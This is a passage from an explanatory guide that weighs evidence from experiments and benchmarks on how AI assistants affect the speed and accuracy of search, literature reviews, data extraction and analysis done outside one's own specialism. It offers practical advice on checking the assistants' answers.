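| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Products, measurements and calculations per query (up to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The AI tool halved the time, and on the first four choices the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. On the fifth choice, about half the people who used the tool picked the wrong car. They do not seem to have noticed, since both groups rated their results about equally reliable. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about that car or measurement again.

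On the fifth choice, 30 of the 51 people with the AI tool asked a single question, and 23 of them got a wrong answer. Most of those 23 had pasted in the question as the experiment worded it. Ten people asked two questions, and four of them chose wrongly. All 11 who asked four or more questions chose correctly. Asking separately for two measurements of two cars takes four questions. Participants decided for themselves how to ask, so this doesn't prove that splitting up a question prevents errors, but doing so is an easy precaution when the answer matters.

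The faster tool saved 1.8 minutes per choice, or 180 minutes over a hundred choices. Suppose one question in ten led to model errors as bad as those on the 4Runner question. Accuracy fell by 46 percentage points on that question, so the tool would cause 4.6 extra wrong choices per hundred. By this rough calculation, it would save time overall only if a wrong choice wasted less than about 39 minutes (180/4.6). It would therefore be worth using to choose printer paper but not a delivery van.

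Checking every answer would use up much of the time saved. Many people with the search engine found a page that listed both measurements for both cars. Opening that page to check the assistant's answer takes most of the work of finding the answer without the assistant. In the earlier formula, the checking time c is close to H, the time to do the task alone. Most of the gain on small lookups therefore comes from questions where a mistake would do little harm and the person doesn't check.

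GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and an assistant that opens the manufacturer's page should do better with the 4Runner. The participants' readiness to accept the first answer is less likely to depend on the model. However, they earned a flat $4 whatever they chose, and people buying a van for themselves would probably check the answer more carefully.

### Colour-coded warnings

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a warning would make people check the AI's answers. They gave 120 people a tool that ran on GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see the probability it assigned to each number. One group saw plain text. A second saw numbers in red if their probability was 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw red for the same numbers but no green. Everyone made three choices between SUVs, and the tool was likely to be wrong on the last.

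On that last choice, 26% of the people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Most people in the two groups with warnings asked at least one more question, while most people with plain text decided after the first reply. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in one question on both the second and third choices. All 19 were right on the second choice and wrong on the third, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question.

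The experiment made the warnings unusually useful. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the third choice, so its confidence was nearly always high when its answers were right and low when they were wrong. Asking again therefore brought up the correct figures. Outside the laboratory, a model's confidence can be high when its answer is wrong, and asking again may produce the same mistake. Even with these unusually useful warnings, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

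### Disputed facts and private files

An earlier paper, *ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023), found in two randomised online experiments that the benefit depends on the kind of fact. People using ChatGPT spent less time on every task than people using Google, and overall performed about equally well. ChatGPT did well on common lookups but poorly on fact-checking, where people had to explore widely to resolve conflicting information. It also helped less when people strongly believed that its results were accurate. People given both tools often picked the one that suited the task, and their results fell between those of the other two groups.

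The chatbots of 2023 are outdated, but it still makes sense to distinguish simple lookups from questions on which sources disagree. If every page gives the same length for a car, one page is enough and a summary loses nothing. But when two pages disagree about whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the person needs to know who wrote each page, when, and about which country, and a short answer may leave those details out.

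Searching one's own files is different again, because no public web page contains the answer. The treasurer may remember that the committee agreed to raise the fee, but not whether the decision was in an email, the minutes or a calendar note. A keyword search for "fee" misses a message that says "subs go up to £40". In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, Edelman, Ngwe and Peng tested an early version of Microsoft's Copilot in two randomised trials with 310 people in total. Participants retrieved information from files, emails and a calendar, caught up on a missed meeting, and wrote marketing text. Those with Copilot were faster, even when the researchers took accuracy and quality into account.

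Checking is also easier here than on the open web. If the assistant cites an email of 3 March, the treasurer can open it, recognise the sender and remember the discussion. A reply that no such decision exists is harder to trust, because the assistant may have missed a scanned page or a folder it couldn't open. The only full check is to search everything by hand.

### AI summaries in everyday search

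Many people now get AI-written answers without choosing an assistant, because Google puts a summary called an AI Overview above many of its search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment on these summaries with 1,065 people in the United States in January and February 2026. Participants kept a browser extension on their computers for two weeks. They were randomly assigned to see Google as usual, to see it without AI Overviews, or to have every search sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

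An overview came up on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw it opened 0.38 outside pages on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. Those who saw it opened no outside page 72% of the time, compared with 54% for those who didn't. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page. People who saw overviews did not search more or less often. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

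A person who ends a search without clicking may have read the answer on the results page or may have given up. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) concludes that neither a click nor its absence reliably indicates success, and proposes a measure trained on search sessions that people have reviewed. Agarwal and Sen asked the participants directly. Satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it all scored about 4 out of 5, whether or not people saw overviews.

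This may be because the saving was too small to notice. From searches that triggered overviews, people with overviews opened about 16 outside pages in two weeks and people without them opened about 24, a difference of roughly four pages a week. At a minute per page, the overviews would save four minutes a week. More than 95% of participants in these two groups either noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. The survey did not test whether people's answers were right or what they had learned, so the overviews could have made them better or worse informed without affecting the ratings.

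The people sent to AI Mode were less happy. They rated their searches at about 3 out of 5, many dropped out, and some installed other software to avoid the redirect. Because so many left, comparisons with this group are less reliable than the one between the first two. The extension also sent every query to AI Mode, even when someone only wanted to reach a particular website, so the low ratings don't show how people feel about an AI conversation they chose to start.

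Another field experiment shows that AI answers can also change which sources people see. In late 2024, The Washington Post gave some readers who searched its website an AI answer that cited up to five articles, above the usual results. The rest saw only the usual results from the same archive. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an analysis of 37,561 of these readers, found that the AI answers spread readers' collective attention more widely. Unlike the open web, the archive contained only articles the newspaper had chosen.

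### Assistants alongside search

The evidence on whether people search less once they use a chatbot is mixed. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) followed a large panel of American internet users, including 4,394 who started using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. These people then visited more distinct websites each week, and the increase lasted for weeks. Their use of search engines rose briefly and then declined. Gholami and colleagues note that an earlier study of data from the same company found that people searched less after adopting a chatbot, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* also describes a fall in searching.

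Chatbots may not have caused the increase in websites visited. Someone may start using a chatbot in the week they begin planning a wedding, when they would have visited more websites anyway. Gholami and colleagues suggest this explanation and call their session-level results descriptive. Their finding that browsing sessions with AI Overviews included about two more websites has the same problem, because Google shows overviews more often for complex questions, and people visit more websites for those anyway. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which randomly assigned who saw the overviews, the overviews reduced clicks.

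Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 226 people in detail in 2025. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions involved one, and most of these sessions also included a search engine. People visited an average of 21 websites in sessions with both tools, 17 with search alone and about six with a chatbot alone. When people switched between the tools, their last switch was from search to the chatbot 60% of the time.

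Two-thirds of the conversations with the chatbot sought information, but only about 4% of those were plain factual questions. About 60% asked for an explanation and 24% for a summary. This fits the time savings in the car experiment, since people can usually find a single number quickly enough with a search engine.

### How often models guess

The chance of a wrong answer depends partly on what a model does when it lacks the relevant information. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, designed to measure both what a model can recall and whether it can detect when it lacks the answer. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software.

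The firm calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions left unanswered).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, had the lowest rate, at 4%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at its maximum effort setting. If a model with a rate of 59% answered 65 of 100 questions correctly, it would get about 21 wrong (59% of the other 35).

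A model can know more than another and still give more wrong answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining it with the firm's other figures gives approximate results for two models from the autumn of 2026:

| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
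| Partly right or unanswered | 36 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. For someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, Claude is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone who checks every answer loses only the time spent checking the wrong ones, and may prefer Claude because it gives more right answers.

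These percentages are higher than a person should expect in everyday use, because the current version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy for most models. It also measures recall, and an assistant that looks up a fact has less need to guess. The figures change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, two months before the newer version reached 59%. The most cautious models were not available to everyone at first. Google was still limiting Carbon to selected users when Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in late October.

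### Whether citations make an answer safer

People have to open the links in an AI answer to check it against its sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that Google users very rarely clicked on the sources cited in AI Overviews. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks.

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) also describes a large experiment in which references significantly increased people's trust in AI search results, even when the references were wrong or invented by the AI. In their own comparison of web addresses, AI search cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility sources than traditional search. People who judge an answer by its number of references may therefore trust it more than people who see none, without having better reason to.

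There are fewer audits of whether AI answers match their sources than tests of what models know. In tests by the European Broadcasting Union, which Voronoi, a website for data charts, reported in late 2025, AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. Newer models may do better, and news is a hard test because stories change from hour to hour. The figure shouldn't be applied to stable facts such as a car's length, but it is a good reason to open the source of any claim about a recent event before acting on it.

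Opening the source is a better way to check an answer than repeating the search. A repeated search may draw on the same faulty page or return no AI answer at all. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study in which Google showed an AI Overview on some searches but not others for 33% of repeated queries.

A better approach is to ask for an answer that is quick to check. The insurance customer could ask for a table with one row per policy, giving the exact sentence that covers or excludes a slow leak and its page number. Searching each document for that sentence takes seconds. If the sentence isn't there, the customer has found an error without reading the policy. If it is there, they should still read the paragraphs around it, because an exclusion often has exceptions.

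### When plain search is still the better choice

Web search is quicker than an AI assistant when a person wants a particular page, such as a tax form, a login screen or a shop's opening hours. Reading the assistant's answer adds a step, because the person still has to open the page.

Web search is also better when the person would open the source anyway. Someone about to spend $30,000 on a van should read the manufacturer's specifications regardless of what an assistant says, so asking the assistant first saves little. The specifications also show whether the cargo figure is for seats up or seats down, the detail that misled about half of the AI tool's users in the car experiment.

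When a fact is disputed, a page of search results shows who makes each claim, while an assistant's answer may merge the claims. An assistant can still help by listing the main positions and the terms each side uses. The person can then search for those terms and read the strongest source for each position.

The same division of work suits long documents. The insurance customer may search a policy for "leak" and find nothing, because the insurer calls it "seepage" or "gradual damage". An assistant can suggest such terms in seconds, and a wrong one wastes only one search. The customer then looks for each term in all four policies and reads every matching clause in full. If a policy contains none of the terms, the customer still has to read its list of exclusions, since the insurer may have described the leak differently.

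## Gathering many sources and summarising them

A small literature review can tell a physiotherapist what thirty papers found about one exercise. A briefing condenses documents somebody already has, such as the 200 pages a school governor receives before a meeting. A market overview draws on prices, product pages and customer reviews, for example to help a sports club choose booking software. This work is expensive even for organisations that do it often. The UK's Department for Business and Trade found that its rapid reviews of research were slow and costly enough to delay policy work (*Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

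The work has six steps: frame the question, search for sources, screen out the irrelevant ones, extract the facts, weigh them and write the summary. A mistake in one step carries into the later ones. If the search misses an important study, the summary will leave it out and still read just as smoothly.

Ought, the organisation that tested factored evaluation, built a research assistant called Elicit on a similar idea. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller describe the tool as it was in early 2022, when it ran partly on GPT-3. Ought studied how researchers work, split the job into about ten smaller tasks and had language models do each one, rather than training a model on finished reviews. A user could therefore open the entry for a single paper and see which passage an answer came from.

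### Framing the question

A researcher might ask of a paper, "What was the effect?" Ought's *Elicit*, a 2022 plan for the tool, explains how a program could break this into questions with definite answers:

- Which groups of people did the study include?
- Which treatments did each group receive?
- Which outcomes did the researchers measure for each treatment?
- How large was each effect, and was it statistically significant?

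The physiotherapist's question also needs to be more specific. "Does the exercise help?" could refer to pain after six weeks or to running again after a year, and a study can find an improvement in one but not the other. If the physiotherapist doesn't say which one matters, the assistant may mix them. This mistake is much easier to see in a table with columns for the outcome and the date of measurement than in a paragraph that concludes the exercise "is effective".

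In a market overview, a club's question "Which booking software is best for us?" becomes several narrower questions about price, number of members, card payments and data export. The club still has to decide how much each one matters.

Elicit worked best in 2022 on questions about the effect of one thing on another. Policy questions often don't fit that form. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in a programme that answers questions from the UK Foreign Office. Researchers used a general chatbot, an AI research assistant and software for systematic reviews on 19 research products, which each took one to twenty days. They recorded quality, validity, relevance, verifiability and speed, and discussed their experiences in workshops. They found the tools promising in the early stages of research but of limited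 use for complex questions with many parts.

The pilot ran from October 2024 to April 2025, so it is weak evidence of how well the newest models handle such questions. A more lasting problem is that developers designed many review tools for medicine, where studies have standard formats and databases. There may be few studies of a politically sensitive subject in a little-studied country, and the best source may be a local report that no academic database lists.

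### Searching and screening

Byun and Stuhlmüller point out that a researcher who searches by keyword may need hours or days to discover the phrase another field uses for the same idea. Elicit instead ranked papers by how likely they were to answer the question, even if they shared no words with it. Users could also select useful papers and have Elicit search the studies those papers cited and the studies that cited them. Many researchers do this by hand, but the number of papers to open soon becomes unmanageable.

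Ought gave an example of a search and screening plan for the question "How does caffeine affect longevity?":

1. Find the 1,000 papers most likely to contain relevant information.
2. Keep those published after 2015.
3. Read the titles and abstracts to find relevant randomised trials.
4. Keep trials with at least 100 participants.
5. Keep trials on humans.

The user could change any step before the program ran it, which matters because every step can lose studies that belong in the review. If each of five steps keeps 95% of them, 77% remain at the end, so the physiotherapist would get about 23 of the 30 relevant papers. A program that reads only abstracts may also drop a trial if its abstract doesn't give the number of participants.

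Readers can't tell from the result alone which studies are missing. Avis and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI tools can miss critical papers because they cover too few sources or can't access databases behind paywalls. One test is to list, before searching, two or three studies that certainly belong in the review. If the assistant fails to find one of them, it has probably missed others.

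Software helped reviewers screen articles long before chatbots existed. Avis and colleagues describe work from 2010 in which a program ranked articles so reviewers could read the most promising ones first. More recently, the National Collaborating Centre for Methods and Tools built two AI tools to reduce screening time and improve accuracy, according to BR-UK's *Using AI in Research Reviews*.

When an assistant screens papers, rejecting a relevant one is worse than keeping an irrelevant one, because the reader can discard an irrelevant paper in a minute but a relevant paper that was rejected is missing from the review. So it makes sense to tell the assistant to keep papers it is unsure about and to list every rejected paper with a reason. Skimming a hundred one-line reasons takes a few minutes and often reveals that the assistant has misunderstood a rule, for example by rejecting every study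 that calls the exercise by another name.

### Extracting the details

The next step is to copy the same facts from every source into a table. For the physiotherapist, these might be the number of patients, the exercise, its duration and the change in pain. An assistant may report how many patients joined a trial when the result covers only those who finished, or mistake a score from before treatment for the outcome.

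In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) tested how much an assistant helps with this work. They recruited 13 clinical trial coordinators, who have to find practical details in a trial's protocol, the document that sets out how to run it. Some protocols are more than 100 pages long.

Each coordinator worked on two protocols, chosen at random from 23, and extracted up to four of six kinds of information from each. They started one with an empty spreadsheet and the other with a spreadsheet already filled in by an AI system, which they had to check, complete and correct. The order was random.

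The median time fell from 150 minutes by hand to 90 with the AI, and the mean from 168 to 121. The coordinators timed themselves, so these figures are approximate. The AI had already filled in the table, so they spent most of the 90 minutes checking and correcting it. Checking and correcting therefore took about 60% as long as doing the whole job by hand.

The table shows accuracy scores out of 100. The last column gives the AI system's scores across all the protocols, before any coordinator corrected its work.

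| Information | Coordinator alone | Coordinator with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects and safety | 46 | 76 | 78 |
| General facts about the trial | 74 | 80 | 76 |
| Who may take part | 97 | 94 | 78 |
| Treatments | 56 | 67 | 69 |
| Equipment and storage | 49 | 50 | 46 |
| Schedule of visits | 66 | 69 | 71 |

The AI helped most with safety information, which is often scattered across a protocol. Coordinators working alone left difficult fields empty, copied the same general sentence into three fields and dropped a digit from a trial's registration number.

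The last two columns are more worrying. In five of the six categories, coordinators with AI scored within about four points of the AI alone, so their corrections seem to have added little. They greatly improved only the rules on who may take part, where the score rose from 78 to 94, probably because protocols usually give these rules in one list, which a person can compare with the spreadsheet line by line. A missing storage requirement is much harder to notice because it could be anywhere in the document. This pattern is suggestive at best, since each group had only 5 to 11 results per category and each column covers different protocols.

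The scoring may also favour the AI. GPT-4o graded the answers against reference answers that other AI models had helped to write. Human experts reviewed a sample of the reference answers and agreed with nearly all of them, but the reference answers contained more detail than people usually write down, which penalised coordinators who gave short answers. Babaeipour and colleagues also work for the company that makes the system.

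Their other tests offer some support for Ought's approach of splitting up the work. The system in the experiment asked a separate question about each small group of facts and gave the model only the relevant passages. It scored 70% on average, although it mostly used a smaller model than GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 63% when it received the whole protocol and one long request for each kind of information. When asked this way to define an adverse event, GPT-4o once returned the trial's rules for classifying bleeding.

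Splitting the document did worse than keeping it whole on the list of who may take part (78% against 91%). Babaeipour and colleagues think the lists were too long for the part of the system that finds relevant passages. The physiotherapist can apply both results by asking about one outcome at a time and giving the assistant whole tables and lists.

A later version of the system, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, scored 88%. Coordinators would start from a spreadsheet with fewer errors to correct. The remaining errors may be harder to find, though, and the experiment did not test how well people check the newer version's output.

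As in the comparison of insurance policies, every entry in the table needs its source sentence and page number. The table should say "not reported" where a paper omits a fact, because an empty cell could also mean that the assistant failed to find it.

### Weighing the evidence

Suppose the physiotherapist finds six studies of the exercise. Five have 20 patients each and report that pain fell by 2 points on a ten-point scale. The sixth has 400 patients and reports a fall of 0.2 points. A summary that counts studies will say that five out of six found a clear benefit, and the simple average is 1.7 points. Weighting each study by its number of patients gives

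(100 × 2 + 400 × 0.2) / 500 = 0.56 points.

The exercise looks far less impressive, although every number in the first summary was right. Even a large study can be misleading if the patients chose their own treatment, and several papers may report on the same group of patients. Small studies that find nothing are also less likely to be published.

Elicit used a separate model to recognise randomised trials, and searched later papers for those most likely to criticise a study's methods. In 2022 Ought also planned to break the judgement of a study's quality into smaller questions. For the exercise trials, these might include whether patients were randomly assigned to exercise, how many dropped out and whether the people measuring pain knew who had exercised. An assistant can look up the answers and a person can check each one.

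Byun and Stuhlmüller warned that language models might become good enough to speed up writing but not to evaluate arguments and evidence well, which would give academics who publish weak work quickly an advantage over more careful ones. Models are much better now, but a reader still can't tell from a well-written paragraph whether its author weighed the studies or merely counted them. A table that lists each study with its size and design lets the reader see the difference.

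A market overview makes the same mistake if it counts ten web pages as ten independent opinions. Several may repeat the same press release, and a comparison site may earn a commission from the product it recommends. The sports club should check where each claim originated and who gains from it. A complaint from a club of similar size may deserve more weight than five product pages.

### Writing the summary

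Elicit used GPT-3 to write a one-sentence answer to the user's question for each paper it found. Its developer, Ought, discovered that these answers were sometimes irrelevant or contained claims the abstract did not support, even though GPT-3 was given the whole abstract and could have copied the best sentence from it.

Ought then trained the model on examples of good answers. Its sentences became more relevant and easier to understand, but at first it also made up more than before. Training on better examples reduced this problem but didn't solve it. A summary that answers the question more directly can therefore be less faithful to its sources.

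Invented references used to be the most obvious failure. Avis and colleagues report that Haman and Školník asked ChatGPT in 2023 to find papers for a literature review. Two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and Haman and Školník advised researchers not to use it. Two years later they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, found it very effective at identifying real and influential papers, and strongly recommended it.

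That is a complete reversal, so old warnings about invented references are a poor guide to current tools. But a list of real, influential papers can still leave out a recent trial that few people have cited. A real paper can also fail to support the sentence that cites it. The study may have measured strength when the sentence is about pain, or the paper may mention the claim only as another study's finding. Sometimes the summary says the exercise helps when the paper says only that it "may" help.

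Deep research tools make these problems harder to see because the person reads nothing until the report is finished. That saves time but can make the person more likely to accept a serious error. The person can reduce that risk by asking for the search terms, a list of rejected sources and a table of extracted facts along with the report.

Checking a few citations at random is more likely to expose a careless report than to find the few bad citations in a good one. If 6 of 60 citations are wrong, a random check of 10 has about a one in three chance of finding none of them. When time is short, it is better to check the citations the conclusion depends on. For the physiotherapist, these are the largest trial and any study that would change the advice to patients.

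### Two reviews of the same question

In early 2024, the UK's Behavioural Insights Team compared the whole review process with and without AI (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*). Two junior researchers with similar experience and the same instructions separately reviewed how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to screen and summarise them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT to help write the review.

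| Hours spent | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing studies | 34 | 15 |
| Combining the findings | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher with AI finished in 23% less time. She or he was 36 hours ahead at the end of the first draft, but lost almost nine of those hours in revisions because the government departments that had asked for the review thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker. Selecting studies also took longer with AI, because the researcher without it had already looked closely at the papers during the search and could choose between them quickly. Reading a paper helps with several later steps, so skipping it saves less time than the reading would have taken.

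Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality. Each review identified six ways technology affects growth, and the researchers classed four of these as similar. Some of the matches are loose, though. On costs, one review concluded that larger firms can more easily afford new technology, and the other that new technology can lower costs and barriers, especially for smaller firms. A minister could take opposite views from these about which firms need help.

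The reviews also relied on very different evidence. One cited 20 studies and the other 22, but only four appeared in both. A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a rough idea of what this means. If two searches independently draw from the same pool, the size of the pool is about

studies in the first list × studies in the second list / studies in both.

Here that is 20 × 22 / 4, or 110 studies, of which the two reviews together cited 38. The estimate is crude because both researchers were choosing a short list of good studies rather than trying to find them all. It still suggests that either review could have cited many other papers.

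The physiotherapist can use the same calculation with two different search tools. If one finds 30 relevant papers, the other finds 25 and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 37 or 38. Together the searches have found 35 of them, so few are missing. If only five appear in both, the estimate is 150 and the search is far from complete. Two tools that use the same database will tend to find the same papers, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

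Only one researcher worked on each side, so the 27-hour difference and the different choice of studies could come from differences between the two people rather than from AI. The AI tools are also very old now. The figures are most useful for showing where the time went. Reading was much faster with AI, while selection and revision were slower.

### Why gathering can suffer while summarising improves

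In July 2026, Klier and colleagues reported a study in which 128 knowledge workers did three kinds of task: acquiring knowledge, packaging it and creating something new. Workers with AI were faster on all three. Their work was better on packaging and creation but worse on acquisition.

The study probably comes from a project with the industrial group Liebherr. The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* lists the project's tasks as researching information, summarising content and developing ideas. A control group did the same tasks without AI. Employees who performed worse without AI gained the most from it, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst performers.

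Working too fast may partly explain why people with AI did worse on one of the three kinds of task, but it can't fully explain it, because they were faster on all three. Speed may do more harm when people gather information, because someone who stops early misses sources they don't know about, while someone summarising a document still has it in front of them.

The workers may also have had little to gain because they already knew how to research their own field. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an advertising experiment in which skilled people's work got worse when they let AI write most of the content, but not when they used it only for feedback. But skill alone doesn't explain why the same kind of employees improved at summarising, unless they were already much better at research than at summarising.

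A more convincing explanation is that the assistant had the material it needed for one task and had to find it for the other. If so, AI should help people find information when someone supplies the documents. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) tested this in a randomised trial with two tasks, finding information in complex documents and analysing data. AI was better suited to the document task, particularly for combining information from well-structured texts. The clinical trial coordinators also became faster and more accurate when the answers were in a protocol they had been given.

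Both results suggest that AI is weak at open-ended searching rather than at acquiring knowledge in general. In an open-ended search, the assistant can miss a source, choose a poor one or fill a gap with a guess.

Differences in grading could also explain some of the split. Graders can mark facts in a research task as wrong or missing, but they may give a clear, polished summary a high score even if it leaves something out. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving people the same question with and without a folder of the right documents, and having graders score the facts and the writing separately.

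*Towards Generative Monoculture?* (Bottesch, 2025), a field experiment with 99 employees of a multinational industrial company, found that AI also made their work more alike, in both style and content, on all three kinds of task. It found some early evidence that better prompts and more critical use of the results could reduce the effect. For a literature review, this means that a colleague who asks the same assistant the same question may not provide a real second opinion, because both people could miss the same trial and become more confident when they agree.

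The school governor with 200 pages of meeting papers is therefore in a better position than the physiotherapist. The governor can upload everything, ask which decisions the meeting has to make, and open the page each claim comes from. The physiotherapist can get closer to this by splitting the work into two steps. The assistant first searches and returns a list of papers, which the physiotherapist corrects and adds to. The assistant then reads and summarises the chosen papers.

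## Analysis and drafting outside one's own specialism

Someone who has the right documents may still not know how to analyse them. The treasurer of the sports club might want to predict which members will cancel, and the school governor might have to turn 200 pages into a recommendation about the budget. In an organisation, people used to pass such work to a colleague with the relevant training, like a data scientist or professional writer. An assistant can replace that colleague only if it helps a non-specialist do the work nearly as well as a specialist.

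Research on such gaps began with writing. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks and randomly chose who could use ChatGPT. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that people with ChatGPT finished sooner and their texts scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average writer past about two-thirds of the people without it. Weaker writers gained more than strong ones. But these professionals could have written the texts themselves, and most could probably judge their quality, which people working outside their own field often can't do.

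### Consultants doing a data scientist's work

In the spring of 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, tested whether ordinary consultants could do data science with ChatGPT. The 573 participants worked for the consulting firm BCG, and most had never written code or knew only the basics. A random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and received a short training session in it. The others had a session on Google and on websites where programmers answer questions. Each person did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

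- **Coding:** write a program that cleans and combines two messy sales files, then finds the five customers with the highest average.
- **Statistics:** find the mistakes in an analysis plan written by an AI, interpret charts and work out probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past football results to build a model of how predictable each match was.

The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if a participant just let it answer. As a benchmark, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gives the detailed results.

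| | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points below the data scientists, without ChatGPT | 63 | 32 | 43 |
| Points below the data scientists, with ChatGPT | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Share of the gap closed | 78% | 62% | 40% |
| Average minutes, without ChatGPT | 78 | 63 | 68 |
| Average minutes, with ChatGPT | 70 | 66 | 54 |

ChatGPT raised the consultants' scores by 49 points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, but those who used it still did worse overall than the data scientists. Consultants who could already code came within 5 points of the data scientists' benchmark on coding and statistics, but remained 20 points short on prediction. ChatGPT saved no time on the statistics task, which consisted largely of judging somebody else's analysis.

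The coding task came with detailed rules for handling missing and duplicate data, so participants did not have to decide what counted as clean data. According to BCG's own account of the experiment, many of them also regularly cleaned data with other software and knew what a correct result should look like. Consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' score with ChatGPT, compared with 29% without it. On the prediction task, participants had to decide for themselves what "predictable" meant, and ChatGPT often misinterpreted the goal when they pasted in the whole task.

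The coders also did better on the statistics task, which required no code, so BCG suspects that learning to code teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check. That is plausible, but people who can code have often studied some statistics too.

Wiles and colleagues had planned to mark the coding task as right or wrong, depending on whether the participant named the correct five customers. Only five of the 167 people who submitted it with ChatGPT named the right five, and nobody without ChatGPT did, so the researchers counted correct steps instead. For people with ChatGPT, p in the earlier formula, the chance of a usable result, was therefore about 3%. Someone with 86% of a specialist's score has made a good start if a specialist will finish the job, but a sales team can't use a list with the wrong customers. Lack of time can't explain all the failures, since people with ChatGPT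 had 90 minutes and handed in their work after 70 on average.

A current agent that runs and tests its own code would probably name the right customers far more often. The gap on the prediction task may close more slowly, because part of the difficulty was deciding what to measure.

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions on subjects such as probability and filtering data, this time without ChatGPT. The people who had used it did no better than the others. They had practised for only a few hours and did not know that a test was coming, so the result is weak evidence of what somebody might learn from months of use.

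People who had just used ChatGPT had also become too optimistic about it. The researchers asked both groups how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. On the four it could not solve, the ChatGPT users rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. One good experience with an assistant is therefore a poor basis for estimating how likely it is to succeed at a different task.

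### Two consulting tasks that looked equally hard

An earlier experiment at BCG shows how much the result can depend on the task. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 consultants work that resembled their normal assignments (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). Although the consultants were working in their own field, they had the same difficulty as outsiders in judging when to believe the assistant. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after training in how to write requests for it.

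About half of the consultants developed a shoe for a neglected market, answering 18 questions that ranged from brainstorming to a press release. Graders gave answers written without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10, and those written with it 5.7 to 5.9. People with AI reached the last question 19 to 23 minutes sooner. Consultants who had done poorly on a preliminary task improved by about 43%, and those who had done well by 17%.

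The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with its staff. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

| Brand recommendation | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
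| Coherence and persuasiveness (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

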